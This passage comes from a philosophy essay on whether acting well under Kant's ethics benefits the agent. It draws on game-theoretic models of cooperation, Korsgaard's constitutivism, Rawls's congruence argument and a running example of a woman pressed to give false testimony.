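The last generation would still face the illnesses and natural disasters that universal virtue does not prevent. Englert and Chignell mention Saniye Vatansever's suggestion that people in a fully moral world would become good enough at medicine and climate science to prevent such suffering. They call this "a fairly tall order" and think it does not fit the pessimism of Kant's later essays.

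Even very good medicine would leave some permissible ends unsatisfied, if only because people generally want to go on living and to keep those they love. Reath's goal, taken literally, is therefore out of reach for any human society, but it can still serve as a standard to approach. Institutions can do much to reduce the harm from bad luck even when they cannot prevent it. For example, insurance can allow a farmer's children to stay at school after a flood destroys the farm.

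### Good people in unjust societies

The hardest case for the secular conception, and the one in which people most need it, is when they act on moral principles but cannot count on others to do the same. Reath writes that others may take advantage of them, or manipulate them so that their actions have results they never intended. Their good conduct may also repeatedly achieve nothing, so that they begin to think it pointless. Reath treats this as a problem for Kant's theory as well as for the people concerned, because acting on duty may then seem irrational.

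A believer in the theological conception can reply that another world will correct the injustices of this one. Reath thinks this reply makes the problem seem to disappear without solving it. It may also encourage people to follow general rules rigidly, with little regard for the consequences, because they trust God to take care of them.

Reath himself replies that the ideal directs people to change the conditions under which they lose so much by acting well. The aim is institutions under which a person can act from the moral law and, in doing so, achieve her ends. In Agatha's case, courts would throw out testimony obtained by threats and officials would lose their posts for making them, so she could refuse to lie and still be home in time to cook supper.

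This is a good answer to what people should do about unjust societies, but it's less helpful about what will happen to those who do it. Reform is also good conduct that a regime like Agatha's punishes, often more severely than a refusal to testify, so the first reformers suffer the same harms they hope to end.

Partial reform can also make things worse. Taylor allows for this by requiring only that being nearer to an end be better *other things being equal*, and gives the example of a country that wants to be free of guns. If the first people to hand theirs in are the likely victims of crime, the country has fewer guns but is more dangerous. Similarly, if only half the witnesses in Agatha's town stop lying for the regime, the official learns whom to arrest. Reformers therefore have to consider the order of their changes, and it may be wiser to protect witnesses before urging them to be brave.

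Reath's reply also divides the work differently than a morality of individual heroism would. Agatha has already done her part at great sacrifice and may be able to do little more. Judges, army officers and foreign governments could reduce what everyone after her must sacrifice to be honest, many of them at much less risk than she took. The duty to reform falls most heavily on them, and they may not carry it out in her lifetime.

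## Does acting on shared principles pay when others do not?

The reforms Reath wants may take generations. Until they succeed, people like Agatha have to act among others who will take advantage of them. Economists study such losses with games, which are simplified situations where each person's result depends on what everyone does. One small game is enough to show where the loss comes from and what would reduce it.

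### The helping game

Two neighbours each decide whether to help the other, without knowing what the other will do. A neighbour who helps loses 1 unit, and the other gains 3. The units can stand for anything both want, such as free hours.

| | The other person helps | The other person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A person who helps gets** | 2 | −1 |
| **A person who refuses gets** | 3 | 0 |

If a neighbour helps with probability *p*, a helper can expect 3*p* − 1 and a refuser 3*p*. On a street where nine people in ten help, a helper expects 1.7 and a refuser 2.7. On a street where only one in ten helps, a helper expects −0.7 and a refuser 0.3. Everyone does much better among helpers, and a helper on the first street does far better than a refuser on the second. But on either street, a helper would gain 1 by refusing.

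It is easy to mistake the benefit of living among helpers for a benefit of helping. Suppose each street has a hundred residents and a researcher surveys both together. The helpers average about 1.5 and the refusers about 0.5 because most of the helpers live on the better street.

The loss of 1 measures the gap that other people's conduct leaves in the kingdom of ends. It is the same whatever *p* is, so a helper cannot reduce it by persuading her neighbours to help too. Their help would make her better off, but it would benefit any refuser next door just as much.

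### When like meets like

So far, helpers and refusers have had the same chance of meeting a helper. Suppose instead that helpers have a 70 per cent chance and refusers a 30 per cent chance. A helper's expected net benefit is then 1.1 and a refuser's is 0.9. Let *s* be the difference between the two chances, here 0.4. On average, helpers gain 3*s* more than refusers from the help they receive but lose 1 by helping, so they do better overall when *s* is above one third.

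Families can reach that level. In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2012) consider siblings who each copy the values of one randomly chosen parent. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent and so have the same values. Otherwise, they are no more alike than strangers. That makes *s* one half, which is enough. For half-siblings, who share one parent, *s* is only a quarter. Alger and Weibull add that people also tend to deal with others from the same area, school, culture or religion.

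But even if helpers as a group do better, helping may not benefit any particular person. If a woman's brother resembles her because of their upbringing, she won't change him by refusing to help him, and she will be better off by 1. She loses by refusing only if it changes whom she deals with, for example because people hear about it and avoid her.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) models people who can choose their partners but can see only certain labels, not one another's real preferences. In every stable outcome, people pair off entirely by label. The types that prosper are "parochial" ones, which cooperate with their own kind. This result is awkward for a Kantian, who has duties to everyone. It also offers little help to Agatha, because she chose neither her neighbour nor the official.

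### Meeting the same person again

Helping can also benefit the helper when people expect to meet again. Suppose two neighbours each follow the policy of helping at first and continuing for as long as the other does. Each gets 2 at every meeting. If one refuses, she gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another meeting after each one is *r*, they meet 1/(1 − *r*) times on average, so a neighbour who keeps helping gets an average total of 2/(1 − *r*). This is at least the 3 she would get by refusing when *r* is at least one third.

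Repeated meetings make cooperation possible but do not ensure it. If each neighbour expects the other to refuse every time, neither gains by being the first to help.

The arrangement works because each of them is prepared to stop helping. Someone who helps no matter what gives her neighbour no reason to help back, since he can take 3 from her at every meeting instead of sharing 2. So repeated dealings reward a conditional policy, which may not be what duty requires. "I will help you as long as you help me" resembles the honesty of Kant's shopkeeper. Someone who acts on it may behave for years like someone who acts from duty, until she moves away and no longer has anything to gain from helping. Agatha suspects that her neighbour would betray her, so if she followed a conditional policy, she would testify.

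### Choosing for everyone

Economists usually assume that each person takes other people's actions as given and does what is best for himself. When everyone does this at once, they are in a Nash equilibrium. In the helping game, this equilibrium is for both neighbours to refuse.

In *How we cooperate … perhaps*, Roemer (2015) suggests that people who cooperate ask which action they would most like everyone to take. If two neighbours both help, each gets 2, and if both refuse, each gets 0, so neighbours who ask this question both choose to help. Roemer calls the result a simple Kantian equilibrium. Asking this question can also prevent overfishing. Each fisher on a lake catches more by staying out longer, but if they all do so, they are all worse off. A fisher who asks how long he would like everyone to fish will therefore go home earlier.

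Roemer built a book-length theory on this idea in *How We Cooperate* (2019), which the publisher describes as a challenge to the conventional wisdom of game theory. Roemer thinks people can cooperate without caring about each other. Two people may build a house together only because each wants somewhere to live. But self-interest alone can't explain why someone would ask Roemer's question in the helping game, since a selfish person would notice that they gain 1 more by refusing, whatever the other player does. In Roemer's account, the players also see that they are "in the same boat" and trust each other to act accordingly.

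As evidence, Roemer cites an experiment in which Cox, Ostrom and colleagues had 34 pairs of students play a trust game. The first player could send money to the second, the experimenters increased the amount sent, and the second player could return as much as he liked. Eleven first players sent everything they had. All eleven got something back, and nine got back at least what they had sent, though only three of their partners shared the total equally, as Roemer's rule requires. Trusting players did fairly well here because most of their partners behaved decently. Six other first players, who had sent only part of their money, got nothing back.

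Someone who follows Roemer's rule and meets a refuser gets −1, like any other lone helper. Roemer has claimed that Kantians drive selfish players to extinction in games of pure coordination, where people gain by matching one another's choices. Laslier (2020), in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction*, models the process over time and finds that selfish players do not always die out, even in these games.

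Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, try to protect Kantians from exploitation. In their game, two people can each contribute any amount to something that benefits both. The paper uses another of Roemer's rules, under which a Kantian asks whether she would like everyone's contribution multiplied by the same number.

Suppose each unit contributed adds 1 to both people's payoffs, and contributing *x* units subtracts *x*²/2 from the contributor's payoff. Two selfish people contribute 1 each and end up with 1.5 each, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and end up with 2 each. But when a Kantian meets a selfish person, the Kantian contributes about 1.6 and ends up with only 1.3, while the selfish person ends up with 2.1.

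Sloev and Lianos propose that Kantians apply the multiplication only to what people contribute above the selfish level. A selfish partner contributes nothing above that level, so the multiplication leaves his contribution unchanged. A Kantian paired with him would lose by raising her contribution alone, so she also contributes 1, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians still contribute 2 each. Under this rule, Kantians do at least as well as selfish people whoever they meet, and do better when they meet each other.

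This result makes the Kantian's conduct depend on her partner. In the helping game, the selfish level of help is zero, so she would help other Kantians and refuse everyone else. She reasons the same way each time, but she acts much like the neighbour with the conditional policy. She also has to know what sort of person she is dealing with. If Agatha used this rule with a neighbour she expected to betray her, she could give the official his testimony.

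### How much morality does evolution favour?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, the published version of their work, ask which preferences would survive if people who did better became more common. They find that a mixture of selfishness and morality does. They call someone with this mixture *homo moralis*, and define what such a person tries to maximise as

(1 − *k*) × her actual payoff + *k* × the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does.

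The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0, she is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks, and at 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would give the best result if everyone did it.

In the helping game, *homo moralis* values helping at (1 − *k*)(3*p* − 1) + 2*k* and refusing at (1 − *k*)3*p*. The difference is 3*k* − 1, so she helps when *k* is above one third, however many of her neighbours help. In other games the change is more gradual. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 7 while his partner gets 2. *Homo moralis* starts to cooperate sometimes when *k* passes a quarter, and always cooperates only once *k* reaches two thirds.

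Alger and Weibull's main result is that, when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, evolution favours a *k* equal to *s*, the measure of how strongly people tend to meet their own type. Suppose a few refusers appear in a town of helpers. Each refuser meets another refuser with probability *s* and a helper otherwise, so he averages 3(1 − *s*). The helpers nearly always meet each other and average about 2. If *s* is above one third, refusers do worse and die out. The calculation for the rare refuser has the same form as the formula for *homo moralis*, with *s* in place of *k*. People whose *k* equals *s* already act in the way that would be best for a rare newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by acting differently.

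*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that evolution favours plain selfishness if people meet at random (*s* = 0). It favours *homo kantiensis* only if people always meet others of their own type. At values of *s* in between, it produces just enough morality for people to help where helpers do better on average. If *s* were 0.2, someone who always helped would do worse than a refuser by 0.4 per meeting, and people like her would disappear over the generations. At most, this supports the claim that acting well generally benefits the person who does it, and only in communities where good people mostly deal with each other. The payoffs represent whatever makes a type of person more common, which is different from happiness in Kant's sense because unhappy people can also have many children.

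### A way of reasoning, not a motive

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees object that Roemer's theory tells people which action to take in a game, while Kant's categorical imperative tells them which maxim to act on. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, Roemer (2020) presumes they are right and admits to having been unclear about whether Kantian optimisation is meant to be rational or moral. An earlier model by Van Hees and Braham (2015) represents maxims and intentions separately from actions and outcomes. This lets them ask, as Kant does, both whether a maxim is conceivable as a universal law and whether someone could will it as one.

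The helping game leaves out people's reasons for helping. One neighbour may help because she would do best if everyone followed a rule of helping, and another because the man next door needs help and matters as much as she does. They get the same payoffs, but Kant would find moral worth only in what the second neighbour does.

The difference can also affect what people do. If the helper loses *c* and the other person gains *b*, *homo moralis* helps only when *k* × *b* is greater than *c*. Suppose that if Agatha refuses to testify, her family loses 5 and her neighbour is 3 better off. Then even *homo kantiensis* would testify, because if everyone in that position refused, each would end up with −2. Kant's objection to using the neighbour as a mere tool would still apply, however much Agatha's family stood to lose.

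Roemer acknowledges that his rule has a similar result. If a lone refuser got 7 instead of 3, two people following the rule would each help only three times in four. They would average 2.25, compared with 2 if they always helped. This is a sensible way to share gains, but it would be a strange account of what someone owes a neighbour in need.

*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* also argues that if the payoffs are sums of money, *homo moralis* cares only about outcomes, and that this leaves several regularities in experiments unexplained.

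Braham and van Hees are right about Kant, but a neighbour who helps from duty still loses 1 when the other neighbour refuses to help, the same as one who helps for any other reason.

### What duty requires among wrongdoers

In his essay on a supposed right to lie, Kant seems to deny that people have weaker duties when they live among wrongdoers. He says that one must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is in the house. He adds that if someone lies, and the victim has meanwhile slipped out and runs into the murderer, the liar may justly be blamed for the death.

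Korsgaard (1986) thinks in *The Right to Lie* that one of Kant's own tests, the universal-law formula, permits this lie. On her reading, a maxim fails the test if the action would stop working once everyone did it, as a false promise would. But a murderer who goes door to door asking questions must suppose that people don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe their answers even if everyone lied to murderers. The lie would still work even if people announced in advance that they lie to murderers.

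The humanity formula is stricter. Korsgaard takes it to forbid any way of treating people that they could not possibly agree to. To agree, they must know what is going on and have some power to stop it. A lie works only on someone who doesn't know it is a lie, so nobody can agree to one. In Korsgaard's example, a lender who sees through a borrower's false promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift or pretending to be fooled, so she has not accepted the promise. Lying to the murderer fails this test, as any other lie does.

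Korsgaard concludes that the humanity formula describes an ideal of how people should treat each other, and that morality sometimes allows or even requires what is wrong by that ideal. Kantians therefore need "special principles for dealing with evil". Alexander Pruss, in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, describes the resulting theory as having two levels. The universal-law formula always applies, but the humanity and kingdom-of-ends formulas need not apply in some dealings with evil. *Lying, Deception and Kant* explains that the exception covers people who are defending themselves or someone else.

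Pruss replies that the universal-law formula rules out the lie too. If he is right, the permission to lie needs a different justification from Korsgaard's. Even on Korsgaard's argument, the permission is narrow, because it depends on the murderer hiding that he is one. The official tells Agatha openly what he wants. If everyone lied to such officials, the officials would stop believing the answers, so the argument does not permit Agatha to lie to him. It would permit her to lie to a friendly stranger who asked where the neighbour was and turned out to be an informer.

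Tamar Schapiro defends some flexibility in another way. *Kantian rigorism and mitigating circumstances* (2006) argues that Kantians can hold that actions are right or wrong in themselves and still accept that bad circumstances can corrupt them. Telling the truth to the murderer at the door might be an example. An honest answer normally helps someone make up his own mind, but here it helps a killer find his victim.

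Any such permission is open to abuse, since the official presumably also thinks he is defending his country against evil. The permission must depend on what the other person is really doing, which frightened people often misjudge. It must also cover only what someone does to the *wrongdoer*. Agatha's neighbour has done nothing to her, so a right to deceive murderers gives her no right to slander the neighbour.

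### How much self-protection saves

In ordinary life, protecting oneself can greatly reduce losses. Suppose neighbours meet ten times on average, and everyone on the street is either a refuser or a conditional helper, who stops helping people who refuse. A newcomer who helps everyone every time gains 20 from each conditional helper and loses 10 to each refuser. If she stops helping those who refuse, she loses only 1 to each refuser. A newcomer who always refuses gains 3 from each conditional helper and nothing from refusers.

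If half the street are refusers, someone who always helps averages 5, someone who helps until she meets a refusal averages 9.5, and someone who always refuses averages 1.5. Always helping does better than always refusing only if more than 37 per cent of the street are conditional helpers. Helping until one meets a refusal does better if about 6 per cent are.

Kant's duty to help others does not specify whom to help or how much, so a Kantian may spend her free hours on people who do not exploit her. She need not do this from self-interest, the motive of Kant's shopkeeper. She can stop mending a neighbour's fence because her time would do more good elsewhere, and start again if he is in real need, even if he has never done anything for her. If he collapses on the stairs, his refusal to help others does not permit her to step over him.

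Duties not to wrong people, such as Agatha's duty not to give false evidence, leave no such room. She is punished for refusing to do wrong, whereas she could stop giving help that nobody returns. She may send her children to stay with a relative before the police arrive, and if an informer asks where they are, Korsgaard would let her lie.

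## Is acting well itself part of flourishing?

Hiding the children and misleading an informer would only reduce what Agatha loses by refusing to lie. If acting well is itself part of a life that goes well, she has also gained something that doesn't depend on what her neighbours, the regime or God may do.

People who believe that acting well is part of flourishing may mean that it is one of several things that make a life go well, along with health and friendship, or that it is enough without them. Even the weaker claim needs an argument. Agatha's refusal was right, and it may have helped her neighbour, but neither fact shows that it was good *for Agatha*. Kant comes closest to saying that acting well is good for the person who does it when he describes how virtuous people can regard themselves.

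### Contentment with oneself

Kant says that a man who loses at cards may be annoyed at his own foolishness, but one who wins by cheating must despise himself as soon as he thinks of the moral law. The cheater must admit, "I am a worthless fellow, though I have filled my purse." People therefore judge themselves by two standards and can do well by one while doing badly by the other. Kant calls the satisfaction of someone who does well by the moral standard "self-contentment."

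Kant traces this contentment to a kind of freedom from desire. He thinks that desires change, grow when people indulge them, and leave people feeling emptier than before. Even sympathy is a nuisance, in his view, if it settles what someone does before she has thought about her duty. A person who can stick to moral maxims whatever she happens to want is not ruled by her desires. Knowing she can do this gives her a steady contentment, in which she is "conscious of needing nothing".

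Kant adds that a virtuous person's desires still affect her but no longer determine what she does. So Agatha needs nothing in order to act well, but she still needs a great deal in order to be happy, including rent and news of her children. Happiness depends on how her life is going, while self-contentment concerns only the sort of person she is. Kant describes an upright man in great distress who finds nothing pleasant in life and goes on living only because it is his duty.

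An Aristotelian could agree that this man is unhappy and still hold that he has kept part of a good life. But the satisfaction alone can't be that part. The official may go home content, having persuaded himself that he is defending his country, while Agatha lies awake wondering whether she refused out of stubbornness. If the satisfaction were the benefit, the official would have it and Agatha would not. If the satisfaction benefits only people who really have acted well, then their conduct matters too, and the reason it matters still needs to be explained.

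### Wanting less

In 1798 the philosopher Christian Garve complained that Kant, by denying that virtue makes people happy, had destroyed every incentive to act. In *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness*, Forman takes the complaint seriously. Kant permits people to pursue happiness within the limits of duty, but that permission would be worth little if a readiness to lie clearly served people's happiness better than honesty did. Forman finds a reply scattered through Kant's essays and lectures, though Kant never presented it as a reply.

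The reply starts from how badly people plan for their own happiness. In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant retells the story of Eden as one about reason. The first humans used reason to compare foods and discover new tastes, and their descendants acquired luxuries, along with worries about the future that no animal has. When people compare themselves with others, their desire for money or power can also grow into what Kant calls a passion, a desire so strong that they no longer weigh it against their other desires.

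Kant's remedy is an old Stoic motto, *sustine et abstine* ("endure and abstain"). People should bear misfortune and be ready to do without luxuries. Forman calls this moderate Cynicism, after ancient Cynics such as Diogenes, who lived on almost nothing. It is moderate because Kant does not want anyone to renounce pleasure. He recommends good dinners in good company, and he advises young people to grow fond of work because he thinks people find more contentment in what they do than in what they merely enjoy.

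Virtue needs the same habits as happiness. A man who must have a bigger house than his brother-in-law is seldom satisfied, and he is also easy to bribe. Forman (2012) explains in *Kant on Moral Freedom and Moral Slavery* that someone who depends on satisfying his desires needs other people to work for his ends, so he must gain control over things they value. Someone who wants less has less reason to manipulate anyone. Forman also points out that a man who lies to get a loan is assuming a lot about what the money will do for him, and Kant thinks such guesses are usually poor. It is obvious that honesty will leave someone worse off only in extreme cases, such as when a tyrant threatens torture.

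This is a sensible answer to Garve, but it supports only the claim that morality and happiness tend to go together, not that acting well is part of flourishing. Forman acknowledges this, and grants that someone with no concern for morality might also become happy. A thief, for example, can have modest tastes. Kant himself thought Diogenes "good without virtue", because living simply is not the same as acting from duty.

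Agatha's case shows the problem with going further. If happiness is the satisfaction of desires, she could protect hers by learning to treat her children as comforts she was prepared to lose. Forman raises this difficulty and thinks Kant would recommend something similar, which is that parents love their children and enjoy helping them without letting their own happiness depend on what happens to them. Forman adds that if parents cannot manage such detachment, duty and happiness will conflict more often. But few people would say that Agatha's life would go better if she could lose her children calmly. Similarly, a subject of the regime who has learned to want only to be left alone isn't flourishing, even if he gets everything he wants. Whether a life goes well seems to depend partly on what the person cares about and does.

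### Korsgaard on acting as one person

Korsgaard (2009) argues in *Self-constitution* that the function of an action is to make someone an agent and give her an identity, and that only morally good action can do that. Many philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it derives the rules of conduct from what constitutes an agent.

The argument starts from the difference between what a person does and what happens inside her. If the official bangs the table and Agatha's hand jerks, the movement is a reflex, but her refusal comes from her. Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, had already explained this difference by comparing a person to a state. A state acts only when a decision goes through its constitution, so if a mob burns down an embassy, the state hasn't done it. Korsgaard contrasts this with a view she attributes to David Hume, in which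 reason and passion fight for control and the person acts on whichever wins.

Agatha has several motives in the kitchen, among them fear, love for her children, a mild dislike of the neighbour and the thought that the lie would be wrong. If the strongest simply prevailed, nobody would have decided on the outcome. To decide, she has to stand back from all of them and choose which to act on, and she needs principles for choosing. Pauer-Studer (2017) sets out the argument in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, which describes two such principles. Agatha makes herself a cause by taking the means to her ends, as the hypothetical imperative requires. Following the categorical imperative ensures that she, rather than one of her motives, is the cause.

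Korsgaard defends that second claim by considering what it would be like to act on a reason that applied to one occasion only. Suppose Agatha gave in to fear today without taking this to imply anything about what she should do on similar days. Tomorrow she might act on pity in the same way, and the day after on greed. Nothing would distinguish her from whichever impulse was moving her, so there would be a series of impulses but no person choosing among them. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and thinks it is impossible. To will anything, a person must therefore treat her maxim as a law, which is what the categorical imperative tells her to do.

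If this is right, the moral law is not an extra demand on people, because they could not get along well without it. Korsgaard compares it with logic. Someone who rejected the most basic rules of inference would have a jumble of separate beliefs rather than a mind with unusual opinions.

But people do act badly, so Korsgaard has to explain how they can. She argues that agency comes in degrees. A house is for shelter, and one with a leaking roof is still a house, though a poor one. Likewise, a bad action is still an action, but it is defective because it does a poor job of unifying the person who performs it.

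### The prudent steward

Kant gives an example that challenges this argument. Someone recommends a steward to you, describing him as a man who fully understands his own interests and never misses a chance to advance them. He has good taste, prefers learning and conversation to coarse pleasures, and even helps the poor. But he will use other people's money as his own whenever he can do so safely. Kant expects you to conclude that the person recommending him is either joking or mad.

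The steward is untrustworthy, but he does not seem to act merely on impulse. His principle, "Use clients' money whenever it is safe," covers every safe opportunity for the rest of his life. Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, questions whether Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing can establish the authority of the categorical imperative. The steward's case suggests one reason for doubt, because the argument may show that he needs general principles, but it does not show that he needs principles that everyone could share.

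Korsgaard tries to close this gap later in the book by arguing that reasons are public. On her view, a person who deliberates has to deal with her past and future selves much as she deals with other people, so she must act on reasons that others can share too. The steward does need to cooperate with himself, since next year he must be able to rely on the accounts he falsifies this year. But he can do that while ignoring his clients' reasons for wanting their money back, and ignoring them need not disrupt his own plans.

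Pauer-Studer presses a similar objection. People often do evil with careful planning and steady purpose, and they seem thoroughly unified. Korsgaard can say that such people govern themselves by the wrong law. In Plato's *Republic*, bad cities and bad souls are ruled by honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession, and the steward would fall under prudence. Pauer-Studer replies that if people can govern themselves by some other law, governing oneself does not commit anyone to the categorical imperative, and Korsgaard's case for morality depends on that commitment.

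Pauer-Studer would apply the idea of constitutive rules to the practice of morality instead of to action in general. If a chess player moves a pawn wrongly once, her opponent corrects her. If she keeps doing it, he concludes that she has stopped playing chess. Likewise, someone who breaks a moral rule can still be a moral agent, but someone who rejects morality altogether risks losing that standing. This seems more believable than the claim that such a person is hardly an agent at all. But it gives less support to a link between acting well and flourishing, because the steward may not mind being outside the practice.

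Kant explains bad action differently from Korsgaard. Mudd, in *To What Extent Does Kant's Doctrine of the Highest Good ...*, points out that for Kant only a perfectly rational, "holy" will follows the moral law by nature, while for human beings the law is a demand. Being subject to this demand makes someone a human agent, whether or not she meets it. On this view the steward and the official are as fully agents as Agatha is. That explains why they have the same duties as she does, but not why fulfilling those duties would make them better off.

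### Is unity good for the person who has it?

Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, unity might be only a condition of having a good life, rather than part of what makes that life good.

Some kinds of disunity clearly harm people. A man who resolves every night to stop drinking and abandons the resolution every morning cannot carry out any of his plans, including the ones he cares about most. But the kind of unity he lacks is constancy, and the steward has plenty of that. To show that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, Korsgaard needs a kind of unity that wrongdoers both lack and are worse off without.

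Inner conflict is not always a defect, either. Agatha wants her children to be safe, and part of her wants to sign whatever the official puts in front of her. A mother who felt no such pull would suffer less, but her life would hardly be better. Korsgaard can accept this, because Agatha's refusal can be her own act even though part of her opposed it, just as a law can be the act of a whole state even though a third of parliament voted against it.

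This makes Agatha the author of what she did, which she would not have been if she had let fear decide. Many people value authorship for its own sake, and would rather live with a hard choice of their own than with one that somebody frightened them into. They can reasonably claim that authorship is part of flourishing. But the steward is also the author of what he does, so authorship alone does not favour acting well.

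### Rawls on justice as part of a person's good

John Rawls asked more directly whether being just is good for the person who is just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life, so nobody can favour landlords because he owns a house. In section 40, Rawls interprets this arrangement in Kant's terms. People who know about themselves only what is true of any free and equal rational being choose the principles that suit such a being. Acting on these principles expresses a person's nature as free and equal. Someone who acts from greed or pride of rank instead lets accidents of birth and circumstance determine how he lives.

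Rawls meant this to answer an objection from Henry Sidgwick. If freedom consists in living by one's own principles, a scoundrel who freely chooses bad principles seems to express his freedom as fully as a saint does. Rawls replies that free and equal people who did not know their positions in society would not choose the scoundrel's principles, so the scoundrel does not express his nature as a free and equal person by acting on them.

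In Section 86, Rawls turns to the person's good, which he takes to be what she would rationally plan for if she knew the relevant facts and thought carefully. He does not count being just as part of it from the start, since that would assume what he wants to prove. He calls a society well-ordered when everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do. He then asks whether people in such a society would endorse their own sense of justice or be better off without it.

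Rawls gives several reasons for thinking that people in a just society would endorse their desire to act justly. A secret cheat in such a society has to keep up a pretence in front of people he likes, and he cannot easily choose whom his cheating will hurt, so his friends may be among the victims. Taking part in a just society also lets people share in achievements and develop abilities that none of them could manage alone. On the last, Kantian reason, people want to express their nature as free and equal, and they do so by acting justly, so in practice the desire to express that nature and the desire to act justly are the same. This desire also has to come first, because someone who is just only when it requires little sacrifice lets her conduct depend on her circumstances. Justice and the person's good therefore agree, which Rawls calls congruence.

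The first two reasons are persuasive for a society where most people are just, but they have little force in Agatha's, where people stay out of prison by pretending. The Kantian reason could apply anywhere. Its weakness is that people have more than one nature to express. The steward is a free and equal rational being, but also a man of taste with a gift for languages. Rawls could say that freedom matters more because it allows a person to choose and revise all his other aims. But that makes freedom a condition of any particular kind of good life, and it does not follow that expressing freedom through justice is the most important part of such a life.

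Rawls later stopped relying on congruence, for a different reason. He had used it to explain why a just society would last. Its citizens would keep it going because each, on reflection, would find justice good for her. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he concluded that this was unrealistic, because reasonable people under free institutions come to hold different religions and philosophies. A Catholic may think justice good because God wills it and a utilitarian because it makes people happier, and neither has to believe that expressing one's autonomy is central to a good life. A government would have to use force to keep all its citizens agreed on such a belief. Rawls therefore proposed an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for different reasons.

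He did not say that the Kantian account of a person's good was false, so a secular Kantian can still believe it about her own life. But she can't assume that her fellow citizens believe it about theirs, or base a constitution on the expectation that they will.

### The contented wrongdoer

Kant would not be surprised if the steward retired at sixty with a fine library and nobody ever found out. Forman quotes Kant's remark in a lecture that "the greater the villain, the less does conscience plague him", which Kant uses against people who think a bad conscience is punishment enough.

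*Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* (2018) argues that Korsgaard's theory cannot adequately account for evil actions and evil people. The best reply is probably that the steward's unity depends on luck. He stays unified only as long as his interests don't conflict, whereas Agatha knows from her principle what to do whatever the official offers. This may be true, but if the steward dies peacefully among his books, his life stayed unified even though it might not have.

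Rawls was more candid, saying that he was not trying to give an egoist a reason to be just. If there are people in a just society for whom justice is not a good, he thought, they will be less happy there than if they could endorse it, and "their nature is their misfortune". But this claim is about a just society, and in Agatha's country such people get promoted.

Another reply is that the steward's life may be going badly even if he is content. A man whose wife and friends secretly despise him may never notice, but most people would not want to change places with him. In the steward's case, the deception runs the other way. His clients like and trust the honest man he pretends to be, so he cannot really have them as friends. This is a good reason to think that wronging the people close to him makes his own life worse, but the argument is weaker if he steals only from strangers. A Kantian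 wants an argument that covers strangers equally, because they have the same claims on him as friends do.

### The good person under torture

In the *Republic*, Plato has Glaucon ask Socrates to show that a just man is better off than an unjust one even if everyone thinks he is wicked and he ends up on the rack. Aristotle thought that anyone who called such a man happy was talking nonsense. He seems right, but this refutes only the claim that acting well is *enough* for flourishing. If the regime tortures Agatha, she can still have one good thing the official lacks, though he is better off in nearly every other way.

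Rawls compares justice with love. People who love expose themselves to grief, but often do not wish they had loved less. Similarly, a just person in terrible circumstances may risk death rather than act unjustly, and if she dies, she has still done what she most wanted to do, all things considered. This fits Agatha's refusal, but it does not show that she is doing well. A person can most want the less dreadful of two dreadful things, and Agatha would have preferred that the official not come at all.

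Torture is also an attack on agency. After enough pain and sleeplessness, Agatha might sign the statement without really deciding to. The official cannot undo her earlier refusal, and if that was a good thing in her life, it remains one. But he may destroy her ability to act as one person, so on Korsgaard's account he can also damage what makes her a good agent. It would be wrong to tell her that he cannot harm the important part of her.

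### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch put a different question to constitutivists in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if nobody can count as an agent without following certain principles, why not be a *shmagent*, someone who does something very like acting but without aiming to constitute herself? Mudd takes Enoch to be asking why a person who does not care about being an agent cannot reject the rules that agents have to follow.

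The usual answer is that nobody can opt out of being an agent. Asking for a reason is already deliberating, which is what agents do, and Korsgaard holds that human beings cannot avoid constituting themselves. Enoch replies that being unable to leave an activity is not a reason to do it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may have no reason to try to win.

A constitutivist may say that the prisoner can step back and think about other things, whereas no one can step back from agency and still think about what to do. That is a fair point against someone who claims to have left agency behind. It is less effective against the steward, who is content to be an agent and asks what he would gain by becoming a *better* one, which is not a self-defeating question.

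In a just society, most people already want to live as free equals, and Rawls explains why they are right to treat justice as part of their good. He has no further argument for someone who does not want this, and that person has not made a mistake in logic. Agatha does want it, and being a person who would not lie about her neighbour matters to her much as playing well matters to a serious pianist. Her life goes better in that respect because she succeeded. This link between acting well and flourishing is constitutive, but so far it holds only for people who care about acting well.

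An Aristotelian would extend it to everyone by claiming that human beings need the virtues as they need food, whether or not they care about being virtuous. Korsgaard has more recently considered whether the Aristotelian virtues are constitutive standards and found some support for the idea in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. But she objects that Aristotle does not show how people make *themselves* into agents by living up to these standards, and so leaves moral responsibility unexplained. The steward would object more simply that he does not need honesty as he needs food, since he has managed for sixty years without honesty and could not have gone a month without food.

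### What duty leaves out

Mudd argues that Kant saw a problem here that constitutivism cannot solve, and that the highest good is Kant's response to it. Mudd distinguishes two ways people can become estranged from part of themselves. One is moral alienation, in which the demands of reason do not move a person even though they come from her own nature. Sergio Tenenbaum raises this worry about constitutivism in general, since it is hard to see how anyone comes to care about rules of agency that have nothing to do with their particular interests. Mudd thinks Kant answers this worry with his account of respect, an interest in the moral law that does not depend on any other desire.

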